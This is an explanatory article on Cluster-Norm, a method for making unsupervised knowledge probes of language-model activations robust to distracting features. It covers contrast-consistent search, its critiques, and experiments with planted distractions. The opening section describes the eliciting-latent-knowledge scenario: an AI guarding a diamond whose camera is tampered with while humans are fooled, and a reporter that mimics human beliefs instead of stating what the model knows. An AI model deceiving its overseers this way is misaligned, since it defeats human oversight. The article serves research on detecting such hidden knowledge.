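# Cluster-Norm: making unsupervised knowledge probes robust to distracting features

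## Finding what a model knows without labels, and why the first method was challenged

Cluster-Norm, short for cluster normalization, prepares a language model's activations before researchers search them, without labels, for what the model knows. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token (a word or piece of a word). The search uses a probe, a small classifier (here linear) that takes activations as input. Cluster-Norm sorts the activations into groups and standardizes each group separately, so that the probe is less likely to pick up a prominent but irrelevant feature of the text.

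Walter Laurito, Sharan Maiya, Grégoire Dhimoïla, Ho Wan Yeung and Kaarel Hänni introduced the method in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They posted the paper on arXiv in July 2024, presented a version at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML that year, and published the final version in November at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The paper responds to researchers at Google and Google DeepMind who had criticized an earlier method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Cluster-Norm changes one step of CCS.

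### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. One part of the system predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. If humans judge that the predicted video looks good, the system carries out those actions. The actions might include swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. A predictor that correctly forecasts the video from a doctored camera must in some sense contain the information that the camera is doctored, even though the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, including where humans cannot check.

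Christiano and colleagues objected to the obvious remedy, which is to train the model to answer questions using cases simple enough that humans are sure of the answer. They argued that two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's own information into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the same video. Both give the same answer to every question that humans answer correctly, so they have the same loss (the number that training tries to make small). They differ only when someone has fooled the humans. If the human labelers make mistakes, training even favors the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

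Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later formally defined ELK in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and proved a general version of this worry by showing that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about the model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The theorem does not address what a researcher might gain by reading the model's internals.

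Using human labels to probe a model's internals brings back some of the same problems. People may not have labels for the questions that matter most, and the labels they do supply may be wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, note that a model trained to imitate human text may reproduce common misconceptions, and that a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Laurito and colleagues raise a subtler problem. A human label records what a human believes, and a model of human text presumably represents human beliefs too, so a probe trained on such labels might detect the model's representation of human opinion. These problems motivate unsupervised methods, which use no labels.

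### From contrast pairs to a probe

CCS, which Burns and colleagues proposed, starts from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For example, a prompt might quote a film review and ask whether its sentiment is positive or negative. The researcher creates a contrast pair by appending "positive" to one copy of the prompt and "negative" to another. One member of the pair is true and the other false, and the researcher does not need to know which. For a factual question, the researcher appends "Yes" and "No" instead.

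The model processes both copies, and the researcher records the activation at the last token of each. Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer of the model, while Laurito and colleagues mainly used a layer about three quarters of the way up. Call the two activations a⁺ and a⁻. They differ in the word at the end and in whether the completed text is true. The trace of the word is strong and useless, since a probe could tell the two copies apart by it without any regard to the review. The original normalization, which Laurito and colleagues call Burns-Norm, removes it:

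ã⁺ = (a⁺ − μ⁺) / σ⁺  and  ã⁻ = (a⁻ − μ⁻) / σ⁻

Here μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of all the positive activations in the dataset, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are the same for the negative ones. Subtracting the mean is the important step. Burns and colleagues used a different scaling factor and described the scaling as less essential.

A toy model shows why subtraction works. Suppose an activation is the sum of three parts: r from the review, w⁺ or w⁻ from the appended word, and +k if the completed text is true or −k if it is false. With equally many positive and negative reviews, the k parts cancel in the average, so μ⁺ is the average review part plus w⁺. Subtracting μ⁺ removes w⁺ from every positive activation, and subtracting μ⁻ likewise removes w⁻ from every negative one. Ignoring scaling, the difference between the two members of a pair is then 2k for a positive review and −2k for a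 negative one, so only the knowledge feature remains, which is the direction that separates answers the model represents as true from those it represents as false.

In the toy model, the subtraction would also delete k if every review in the dataset were positive, because k would then be as constant as the appended word. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also prepare their activations by subtracting the two means, and they list balanced training sets among the conveniences that may have made published results look too good.

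With the activations normalized, CCS trains a probe that multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to the positive member of a pair and p⁻ the probability that it gives to the negative member. The loss for the pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

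confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 is consistent but doesn't indicate which statement is true. Its loss is 0.25, all of it from the confidence term. The confidence term is not enough by itself, because a probe could bring it to zero by giving both statements a probability of 0, which would make the consistency term 1.

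To answer a question, the trained probe averages its two estimates, p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the example with 0.9 and 0.2, the average is 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is "positive".

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, CRC-TPC (contrastive representation clustering via the top principal component). It takes the difference ã⁺ − ã⁻ for every pair, uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the pairs by which side of zero they fall on along it. In the toy model, the differences are all 2k or −2k, so they vary most along k, but real activations contain much more than k.

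CCS reached 71.2% accuracy averaged over ten datasets and five models (excluding a sixth that had been trained on most of the datasets). Asking the models directly and correcting for their bias toward one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with the true labels gave 83.7%. When the prompt opened with a string of absurd answers, UnifiedQA's accuracy on direct questions fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model still knew the right answers when it was misled into giving wrong ones, but Burns and colleagues cautioned that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the prefix may only have confused the model.

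### Which side is "true"

The CCS loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". A probe that outputs 1 and 0 on a pair has zero loss, and so does one that outputs 0 and 1. CRC-TPC has the same ambiguity, since a direction of greatest variance can point either way. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy under both readings and kept the higher one.

This choice takes one bit of information from the test labels, which affects how to read every accuracy figure for these methods. No probe can score below 50%, and a useless probe will on average score somewhat above it. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) measured untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Trained CCS probes did better, but random probes are a fairer baseline than 50%.

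In principle, conjunctions can replace the test labels. If a probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so their conjunction must be false, and the side where the probe puts the conjunction is the "false" side. Burns and colleagues sketched this idea in an appendix, and *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. The method requires a model that represents the truth of both simple and compound statements.

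### The critique

Burns and colleagues had justified CCS by arguing that truth satisfies consistency properties which few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that this is wrong as a statement about the loss. Their first theorem takes any yes/no feature h of the questions, with value 1 or 0. It might be whether the review mentions a dog. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then:

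- the consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0;
- the confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0;
- the averaged prediction is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

So a perfect dog detector has the lowest possible CCS loss, just as a perfect truth detector does. The loss measures a consistency that comes from how the pairs are built, and a detector of any property of the question can satisfy it. The dog detector must still combine the presence of a dog with the appended word, since its output flips between the two members of a pair. A direction in the activations that encodes such a combination is called an interaction feature.

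Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem is that any probe can be converted into another that has exactly the same loss and gives any chosen set of yes/no answers. The conversion replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on each question where the original answer differs from the chosen one. For this proof, and in their experiments, they changed the confidence term, which arbitrarily measured closeness to 0 but not to 1. Under the original loss, a probe that always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.2, while one that always outputs 0.6 has a loss of 0.4. The changed term takes the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives both probes the same loss.

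The theorems prove that the unwanted probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and even if it can, training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe CCS learns depends on the prompt, the model and the optimizer, and that it could be the right one. Restricting CCS to linear probes protects less than it seems to, because when the training pairs are few compared with the thousands of coordinates in an activation, a linear probe can fit almost any labeling of them, and only new questions will show whether the probe generalizes. The theorems show that CCS isn't guaranteed to find knowledge. If it does, the reason must be how models happen to arrange their activations, which has to be tested by experiment. In Farquhar and colleagues' own experiments, which planted random words or a character's opinion in the prompts, CCS often learned the planted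 feature.

Roger's measurements also suggest that the loss does little to single out a probe. On new questions, CCS probes sometimes classified well even when their loss was above 0.2, which is the loss from always guessing 0.4. He also ran CCS repeatedly, each time excluding the directions already found, and obtained 20 mutually perpendicular directions with only slightly declining accuracy. CCS therefore has no unique target, though this would be harmless if all 20 directions sorted statements in the same way.

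### What does the work in CCS

If the consistency loss explained CCS's success, a method without that loss should give noticeably different answers. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with one such method, PCA on the differences (also called CRC-TPC). Two unrelated classifiers that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions by chance. In every case they examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this kind of calculation predicts.

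The researcher Scott Emmons had already drawn the same conclusion from the original results. He estimated that CRC-TPC is about 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that most of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and little from the new loss. Burns and colleagues report average accuracies of 70.1% for CRC-TPC and 71.2% for CCS. The ratio of these accuracies makes the methods look closer than they are, because guessing already gets 50%, but counting only the points above 50%, CRC-TPC still keeps about 95% of CCS's performance.

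There is a mathematical reason for the resemblance. Pick a direction, and let X and Y be the positions of ã⁺ and ã⁻ along it. Normalization has made both averages zero, so the variance that PCA maximizes is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E stands for the average over all pairs. As Laurito and colleagues explain, E[X²] + E[Y²] is large when the positions lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence, and −2E[XY] is large when the two members of a pair fall on opposite sides, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance in the differences will thus tend to have a low CCS loss, whatever it encodes.

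Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested each term of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets where CCS reaches 87% to 100% accuracy. Training with the confidence term alone still gave 81% to 100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. The consistency term, which encodes the logic of negation, was therefore less important than the confidence term, which steered the probe toward the directions along which the activations vary most.

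Their results also limit how far Emmons's observation applies. CRC-TPC and CCS scored nearly the same on these datasets with activations taken at the answer word, but when they took activations at the full stop after the answer, CRC-TPC dropped to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where the typical CCS probe scored between 92% and 98%. So the CCS loss can matter a great deal in some settings. Emmons's estimate came from experiments that used the activation at the answer itself, where the difference between true and false tends to be among the largest.

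Both methods tend to find salient features, those whose directions account for much of the variance, so they find knowledge when it is salient enough. Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of techniques, including prompting methods and probes trained on easier, labeled tasks, and found none that worked reliably when another feature was more salient than truth. A better loss function would have to overcome Farquhar and colleagues' objection that other features can also satisfy consistency conditions. Another option is to build on Burns-Norm, which already removes one salient feature, the appended word, before the data reaches the probe.

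## How Cluster-Norm works, step by step

When Farquhar and colleagues added the word "banana" to the end of half the prompts in a dataset and "shed" to the end of the other half, their CCS probes often sorted the contrast pairs by the added word. This happened even though both members of a pair end with the same word, so the word's effect on the activations should cancel when a probe compares them.

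Laurito and colleagues attribute this to interaction features, like the one the dog detector needs. Here the feature is the exclusive or (XOR) of answer and word. It has one value for "positive" with "banana" and "negative" with "shed", and the opposite value for the other two cases. It flips within every pair, in a direction that depends on the word, so a probe that follows it classifies the pairs by word.

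Burns-Norm leaves the combination in place. It subtracts a single average from the positive activations of banana texts and shed texts alike. The combination has opposite values in these two halves of the dataset, so it cancels out of that average. After normalization it still puts the two members of each pair on opposite sides of zero, which produces high variance in the pair differences and a low CCS loss.

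### Evidence that models encode such combinations

The explanation requires the model to represent the combination along its own direction. If linear probes can read two yes/no features, they can also read whether both are present or whether at least one is. But they can't necessarily read XOR, which is whether exactly one is present. If the four possible cases lie at the corners of a square, no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, so the model has to compute something extra for a linear probe to read XOR.

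Sam Marks doubted the experiment with planted words. When its co-author Rohin Shah defended it online by appealing to XORs, Marks thought the idea "absolutely bonkers". In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Marks set out to show that models don't represent XORs of unrelated features, but his experiments convinced him that Shah was right.

Marks took statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He trained supervised linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. In every case he examined, a probe could classify the XOR of two features with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. One of these was the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation", for which a model has no obvious use. In a variation that closely resembles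 Burns-Norm, he subtracted the average activation of the negated statements from the activation of each one, and did the same for the statements without negation. A linear probe could then no longer detect negation, but could still classify the XOR of negation and name.

These combinations were less salient than the features they combined. When Marks applied PCA, negation lay along the first component and the name along the third, but their XOR was visible only from the sixth onward. A small artificial network in *Compressed Computation* (2025) has a similar asymmetry. A linear probe can read both a feature and its XOR with another feature, but it needs larger weights to read the XOR. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so it tends to find the basic feature.

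That preference does little to protect CCS, because the basic features are removed before the probe compares the pairs. The word cancels within each pair, and Burns-Norm removes the appended answer. Truth is also a combination, as someone noted in a reply to Marks's post. The completed text is true when the appended answer matches the right answer, so its truth is an XOR of the two. The probe has to find this combination among several, and one that involves a conspicuous word may well be more salient.

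It is unclear why models encode XORs that they don't seem to need. Marks reran his tests on a copy of the model with shuffled weights and concluded that the XORs were not just an accident of having so many dimensions. He leaned toward seeing them as a by-product of other, useful computations. A suggestion in another reply is that a model encodes each feature slightly differently depending on which others are present. If so, "positive" is encoded slightly differently in a banana text than in a shed text, and no single average can remove both versions. The effect may not be universal. A reader who tried a similar test on Amazon reviews, with a different model, could read the sentiment and the name with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%.

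### The procedure

Two averages can remove two different traces, provided that the banana texts and the shed texts are in separate groups. Cluster-Norm tries to find such groups without any information about which features are distracting. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the activations of both members of each contrast pair at the final token, at a chosen layer. Laurito and colleagues mainly used layer 24 of the model Mistral-7B, because probes did better in preliminary tests at layers between 50% and 90% of the way up.
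2. Compute the pair mean, (a⁺ + a⁻) / 2, for each pair.
3. Sort the pair means into clusters.
4. Standardize the positive and negative activations separately within each cluster c:

   ã⁺ = (a⁺ − μ_c⁺) / σ_c⁺  and  ã⁻ = (a⁻ − μ_c⁻) / σ_c⁻

5. Train a single probe on the normalized pairs from all clusters, using CCS, CRC-TPC or another unsupervised method.

Only the third and fourth steps differ in substance from the original method. Cluster-Norm clusters pair means because averaging cancels a feature that flips between the two members of a pair and keeps a feature they share. The clusters should therefore reflect the planted word, but not the appended answer or the truth of the completed text. Clustering the individual activations might put true texts in one cluster and false texts in another, and normalization would then remove the difference that the probe is supposed to find.

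For the clustering, Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points separated by sparser regions. They used Euclidean (straight-line) distance and set the minimum cluster size to five. Unlike the common k-means algorithm, HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, which is useful when nobody knows how many distracting features a dataset contains.

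HDBSCAN can also leave points outside every cluster, and Laurito and colleagues do not state whether they dropped such pairs or normalized them as a group. Scikit-learn, the library they used, gives all these points the same label, so code that loops over the labels would treat them as one more cluster. If that group contained both banana texts and shed texts, normalizing it would not remove the distraction.

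The authors trained the probe on 70% of the pairs and tested it on the other 30%. They normalized the test pairs with Burns-Norm instead of Cluster-Norm because they wanted the probe to be a direction in the model's ordinary activation space that also works on new data, and a pair from a different dataset might not belong to any of the training clusters. Using Burns-Norm also made their results comparable with earlier ones. Since the test pairs aren't clustered, the distracting feature is still in their activations, and the probe has to work despite it.

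### A worked example

An artificial model with four coordinates can show the arithmetic. Let l be +1 if the appended answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". Let t be +1 if the right answer is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let d be +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed". Multiplying two of these numbers gives +1 when they are equal and −1 when they differ, so the product acts as an XOR. The product lt is therefore +1 when the completed text is true and −1 when it is false.

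Suppose the activation is (l, lt, 3d, 2ld) and the dataset contains every combination of t and d equally often. The normalization here only subtracts means. Dividing by standard deviations would make the coordinates equally large, but only because this example gives each feature its own coordinate. In a real model, features are usually spread over many coordinates.

| | Answer | Truth | Word | Answer × word |
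|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | l | lt | 3d | 2ld |
| Pair difference before normalization | 2 | 2t | 0 | 4d |
| Pair difference after Burns-Norm | 0 | 2t | 0 | 4d |
| Pair mean | 0 | 0 | 3d | 0 |
| Pair difference after Cluster-Norm | 0 | 2t | 0 | 0 |

After Burns-Norm, the members of a pair lie at 2d and −2d along the last coordinate. The variance of their difference along that coordinate, Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY], is therefore 4 + 4 + 8 = 16. It is only 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 along the truth coordinate, and 9 + 9 − 18 = 0 along the word's own coordinate, even though the individual activations vary most along the word's coordinate.

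CRC-TPC finds the direction of greatest variance in the differences, so it classifies the pairs by word and gets half of them right. CCS tends toward the same result because its confidence term favors directions with high variance, as Schouten and Bloem found.

The pair means are (0, 0, 3, 0) for banana texts and (0, 0, −3, 0) for shed texts, so clustering separates the two words. In the banana cluster, the average positive activation is (1, 0, 3, 2) and the average negative one is (−1, 0, 3, −2). Subtracting the matching average from each activation leaves (0, t, 0, 0) for the positive and (0, −t, 0, 0) for the negative. The shed cluster gives the same result, so the two activations in every pair now differ only in the second coordinate, by 2t.

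On the test pairs, Burns-Norm leaves the 4d in place. A CRC-TPC probe trained on the clustered data gives that coordinate no weight, so it still classifies by truth. CCS is slightly less robust because it starts from random weights, and its loss doesn't change the weight on a coordinate along which the training data don't vary. Some of the starting weight can remain, so the word can still influence the probe's answers.

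### When clustering removes the wrong feature

The same arithmetic also produces failures, which Laurito and colleagues did not work out in this form. They do acknowledge the assumption behind the most serious failure, that pair means contain no information related to knowledge. They write that this seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation.

Movie reviews give a reason to doubt this. Both members of a pair contain the same review, so if the model represents the review's sentiment, both activations will include it. Sentiment also determines which answer is right. We can represent sentiment in the example with a fifth coordinate, 4t, which makes the pair means (0, 0, 3d, 0, 4t). Positive and negative reviews are now 8 apart, while banana texts and shed texts are only 6 apart, so an algorithm looking for two clusters will split the data by sentiment.

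Each cluster is then like the earlier dataset in which every review was positive, and subtracting the averages removes truth along with the appended answer. The pair differences become (0, 0, 0, 4d, 0), so only the distraction remains. If the algorithm finds all four combinations of sentiment and word, no feature remains.

Cluster-Norm removes the combination of the appended answer with whatever shared feature separates the clusters. That combination is a distraction when the feature is the planted word, but it is truth when the feature is the right answer, and the clustering step does not distinguish the two cases. In the paper's tests on movie reviews, Cluster-Norm usually raised accuracy, so sentiment probably did not determine most of the clusters there. The risk of removing truth would be greater for a model that represents the right answer more prominently before it reads the appended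 one.

Subtracting a cluster's means can remove much of the variance along the truth coordinate even when the cluster isn't pure. If m is the average of t within the cluster, a fraction 1 − m² of that variance remains. For example, when "positive" is the right answer for 90% of the pairs, m is 0.8 and only 36% of the variance remains.

Small clusters can also be unbalanced by chance. Five pairs with random labels all have the same right answer with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, and such a cluster loses its truth signal. On average, a cluster of five random pairs keeps four fifths of the signal's variance, and larger clusters keep more. Chance imbalance is therefore a smaller problem than clusters that follow the right answer.

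Real activations do not always behave like the example. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on solutions to school mathematics problems, subtracting the means over the whole training set. When every solution was wrong, this should have removed the truth signal, as it would in a cluster with only one label. Their CCS and PCA probes nevertheless did about as well as after balanced training, or better. When every solution was right, both did significantly worse, as expected from the arithmetic. The probes may have succeeded on all-wrong training data because the truth signal varies in strength. Subtracting the mean removes the signal's average strength, but the contrast between obvious and subtle errors remains and could still lead a probe to the right direction.

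Even when the clusters split perfectly by word, a feature that combines truth and word can remain after Cluster-Norm. Adding a fifth coordinate, c·ltd with c positive, to the original four means that the model encodes truth somewhat differently in banana texts and shed texts. Within each cluster, this coordinate averages to zero over the positive texts and over the negative texts, so Cluster-Norm doesn't remove it. The remaining pair differences are 2t along the truth coordinate and 2c·td along the new one. If c is greater than 1, CRC-TPC chooses the new coordinate and gets the answers right for one word and wrong for the other, so its accuracy is 50%.

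Laurito and colleagues note that their method keeps such terms, which they count among the features related to knowledge. The terms contain information about truth, but a probe can't use it without also having information about which word is present. For an arbitrary word, c may well be small, since XORs tend to be less salient than the features they combine. Negation could be a harder case. Marks found that a truth probe trained on statements without negation transferred less well to negated statements than a probe trained on Alice's statements did to Bob's.

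## Tests with planted distractions

The arithmetic doesn't determine what a real model's pair means cluster by. Cluster-Norm should help if they cluster by the distraction and do harm if they cluster by the right answer. Laurito and colleagues tested the method by repeating experiments in which Farquhar and colleagues had planted a distraction in the prompts. Every prompt then has two known labels, the right answer and the planted feature, so researchers can check which one a probe has learned.

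Farquhar and colleagues had mainly used layer 30 (of 80) of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Laurito and colleagues' main model, Mistral-7B, is a tenth of that size. They also ran the first two experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B. CCS results depend on the probe's random starting weights, so both groups trained 50 probes in each setting and reported on all of them. Burns and colleagues had reported only the probe with the lowest loss. Logistic regression, a supervised probe trained on the right answers, serves as a ceiling for the unsupervised probes.

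These are the average accuracies for Mistral-7B when the prompts contain a distraction:

| Distraction | CCS, Burns-Norm | CCS, Cluster-Norm | CRC-TPC, Burns-Norm | CRC-TPC, Cluster-Norm | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

### Random words

The first experiment adds "banana" or "shed" to prompts containing film reviews from the IMDb dataset. CCS, PCA and the clustering algorithm k-means all classified the reviews accurately from Chinchilla's activations with the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. PCA and k-means separated the banana prompts from the shed prompts instead. The CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, split into two groups, and a substantial number of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

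The sentiment was still present in the activations. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the three directions of greatest variance, the pairs formed clear groups by word and fainter ones by sentiment. On DBpedia, a dataset of short texts to classify by topic, the right choice was more salient than the added word, and PCA and k-means did well. CCS sometimes found the right choice and sometimes the word. The outcome therefore depended on which feature was more salient, as it should if Laurito and colleagues' explanation is right.

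Laurito and colleagues drew their words at random from a corpus and found the same failure in Mistral. Cluster-Norm raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of CRC-TPC from 51% to 81%. This closed about 59% of the gap to the supervised probe for CCS and 70% for CRC-TPC. Part of the remaining gap may come from the test pairs, which still contain the combination of word and answer. Cluster-Norm usually helped with the other models too.

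When Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral directly for the sentiment, it was right 86% of the time, more often than either method with Cluster-Norm. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the distracting word is planted after the answer, so the direct questions couldn't include it. Still, the probes recovered information that Mistral would have given if asked.

The experiment also suits Cluster-Norm unusually well. Each of the two words appears in half the prompts, and the word is the last thing the model processes before the researchers record its activations, so it should strongly affect the pair means.

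### Alice's stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that real datasets are unlikely to contain anything as drastic as a stray "banana". For a more realistic distraction, they introduced Alice, whom the prompt describes as an expert whose answers everyone copies. After the review, they added a statement that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, choosing her opinion at random, and then asked for the model's own view. One member of each contrast pair gives that view as "positive" and the other as "negative".

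Like the planted word, Alice's opinion can mislead a probe only in combination with the appended answer. Here the probe can detect whether the answer agrees with Alice, which is more useful for a model to represent than the XOR of "positive" and "banana". A probe that detects agreement hasn't necessarily found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer.

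In Chinchilla, the unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment. This time the CCS probes didn't split into two groups. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar pattern at the other layers they tried, on two other datasets and in the smaller model T5-11B. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions, stating Alice's opinion once had too little effect to produce the pattern, but it appeared when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

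The distraction was weaker in Mistral. With Burns-Norm, most CCS probes predicted the sentiment no better than chance, but only a few followed Alice's opinion. Cluster-Norm raised the CCS average from 56% to 77%, against a ceiling of 85%. CRC-TPC hardly changed, from 68% to 69%.

Laurito and colleagues attribute the improvement in CCS to the removal of Alice's opinion. This is hard to reconcile with their observation that few probes had learned her opinion. Probes that scored at chance on both labels were presumably using something else, perhaps a combination of the answer and another property of the reviews, and the clustering may have removed that. The result for CRC-TPC also suggests that Alice's opinion was not the main problem. If it had been the most salient contrastive feature, CRC-TPC should have started near 50%, as it did with the random words, and improved once the opinion was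 removed.

The improvement matters more here than in the first experiment because Mistral's direct answers were right only 59% of the time when the prompt included Alice's opinion. CCS with Cluster-Norm was much more accurate, as was CRC-TPC with either normalization.

Averaged over the six models, Cluster-Norm did better than Burns-Norm both with and without Alice's opinion in the prompt. Its advantage was larger with the opinion, but still smaller than in the random-word experiment. Its advantage without the opinion suggests that the reviews contain distracting features of their own. Alice's opinion often distracted the CCS probes in the models other than Mistral, though less than in 2023.

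Phi-2 was an exception, because Cluster-Norm made its probes worse. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the other models, but their measurements give little support for this. When asked directly with the ordinary prompt from the first experiment, Phi-2 classified 84% of the reviews correctly, compared with 51% for both Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B. It was also no worse than those two with the prompts from the Alice experiment. Phi-2's clusters may have partly matched the right answer, which would also lower the probes' accuracy, but this is a guess.

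### Alice's implied opinion

A distraction can be something the model has to infer, rather than a phrase that varies from prompt to prompt. In Farquhar and colleagues' third experiment, Alice chooses between two topics for a text from DBpedia. The prompt begins with three examples of her choices. In the ordinary version, she is always right. In the modified version, she gives the wrong answer whenever the text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The examples stay the same throughout the dataset, and the prompt doesn't state her answer to the final question, so the model has to infer it.

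Half of the final questions were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which side of a probe meant "true". A probe that had learned what Alice would say should then be right about the other topics and wrong about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla behaved this way, while PCA and k-means remained accurate on the company questions. In the two smaller models, the probes on T5-11B mostly learned to tell companies from everything else instead, and those on T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate.

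Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the failure in Mistral or in two other models. Most CCS probes on Mistral were accurate with Burns-Norm alone. A few scored at chance, but none scored near 0% on the company questions, as a probe that followed Alice would. With the modified prompt, CRC-TPC scored 100% on both companies and other topics. There was no failure for Cluster-Norm to correct, so the experiment could not compare the two normalizations.

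Cluster-Norm proposes model size as the most likely reason. In Mistral, the right choice lies along the direction of greatest variance in the pair differences, and Alice's bias is not salient. But the bias strongly affected Mistral's answers. On company questions, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 96% with the ordinary prompt to 39% with the modified one, and on other topics from 98% to 62%. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on company questions fell from 97% to 17%. These models were therefore large enough to pick up Alice's bias, even though it did not dominate the activations that the probes used. Size could still affect how prominently a model represents the bias. The 2023 results for the two smaller models are compatible with that, but those models also differ from Chinchilla in architecture and training.

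This is the paper's clearest example of probes recovering correct answers that the model often did not give, and the probes did so without Cluster-Norm.

Even if the failure had appeared, Cluster-Norm might not have corrected it. Whether the appended choice matches Alice's depends on both whether the completed text is true and whether it is about a company. Cluster-Norm does not remove such combinations of truth with a shared feature, even if the clusters separate companies from other topics perfectly. It would remove this combination only if the pair means clustered by the choice Alice was likely to make.

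### An independent test on mathematics problems

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues reported that Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, using the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contains a problem, two solutions, one right and one wrong, and a claim that the first solution is more correct. In each contrast pair, one prompt ends by labelling this claim true and the other ends by labelling it false.

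The distraction is a sentence in which the user says they are unsure but reports that a professor gave a particular answer. The researchers chose at random which of the two solutions the professor's answer matches. They probed the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified GSM8K problems.

They tested Cluster-Norm only in this setting, not on their full set of datasets. One negative result with one model and one distraction can't show how often the method fails, but a user mentioning an authority's opinion is a more plausible source of error than a random word.

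In Canavan and colleagues' tests of other methods, the loss of accuracy depended on the distraction. The professor's answer lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers altered the punctuation of one solution, for example by replacing full stops with exclamation marks, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. When they changed the tense of one solution, most stayed within 2 points. The researchers suspect that the professor's answer lowers accuracy more because it is more salient to the model.

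Features that nobody planted can also mislead the methods. LIAR is a dataset of political statements in which factual correctness and political leaning are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly every method's predictions matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined the scores of many PCA directions. Civil Comments is a dataset of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods still identified toxic comments at least as well as sexually explicit ones. The exception was a prompting method that repeatedly gives the model its own earlier answers as examples. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note in a shorter account of the research, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that the PCA ensembles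 avoided the distracting feature on LIAR but not on Civil Comments.

We can only guess why Cluster-Norm helped with the film reviews and not with the mathematics problems, but the difference may lie in how cleanly the pair means cluster. In the film reviews, the same planted word, or the same opinion from Alice, occurs in half of the prompts. The professor's answer is a number that changes from problem to problem, and the model has to compare it with both solutions to determine which one it supports. The pair means will cluster by the professor's preference only if the model represents the result of that comparison prominently. It may well represent the subjects of the problems more strongly. Clusters based on subject would each contain prompts where the professor supports the first solution and prompts where he supports the second, so Cluster-Norm would remove little more of the distraction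 than Burns-Norm does. If HDBSCAN found no clusters and the code treated all pairs as one group, the two normalizations would be identical.

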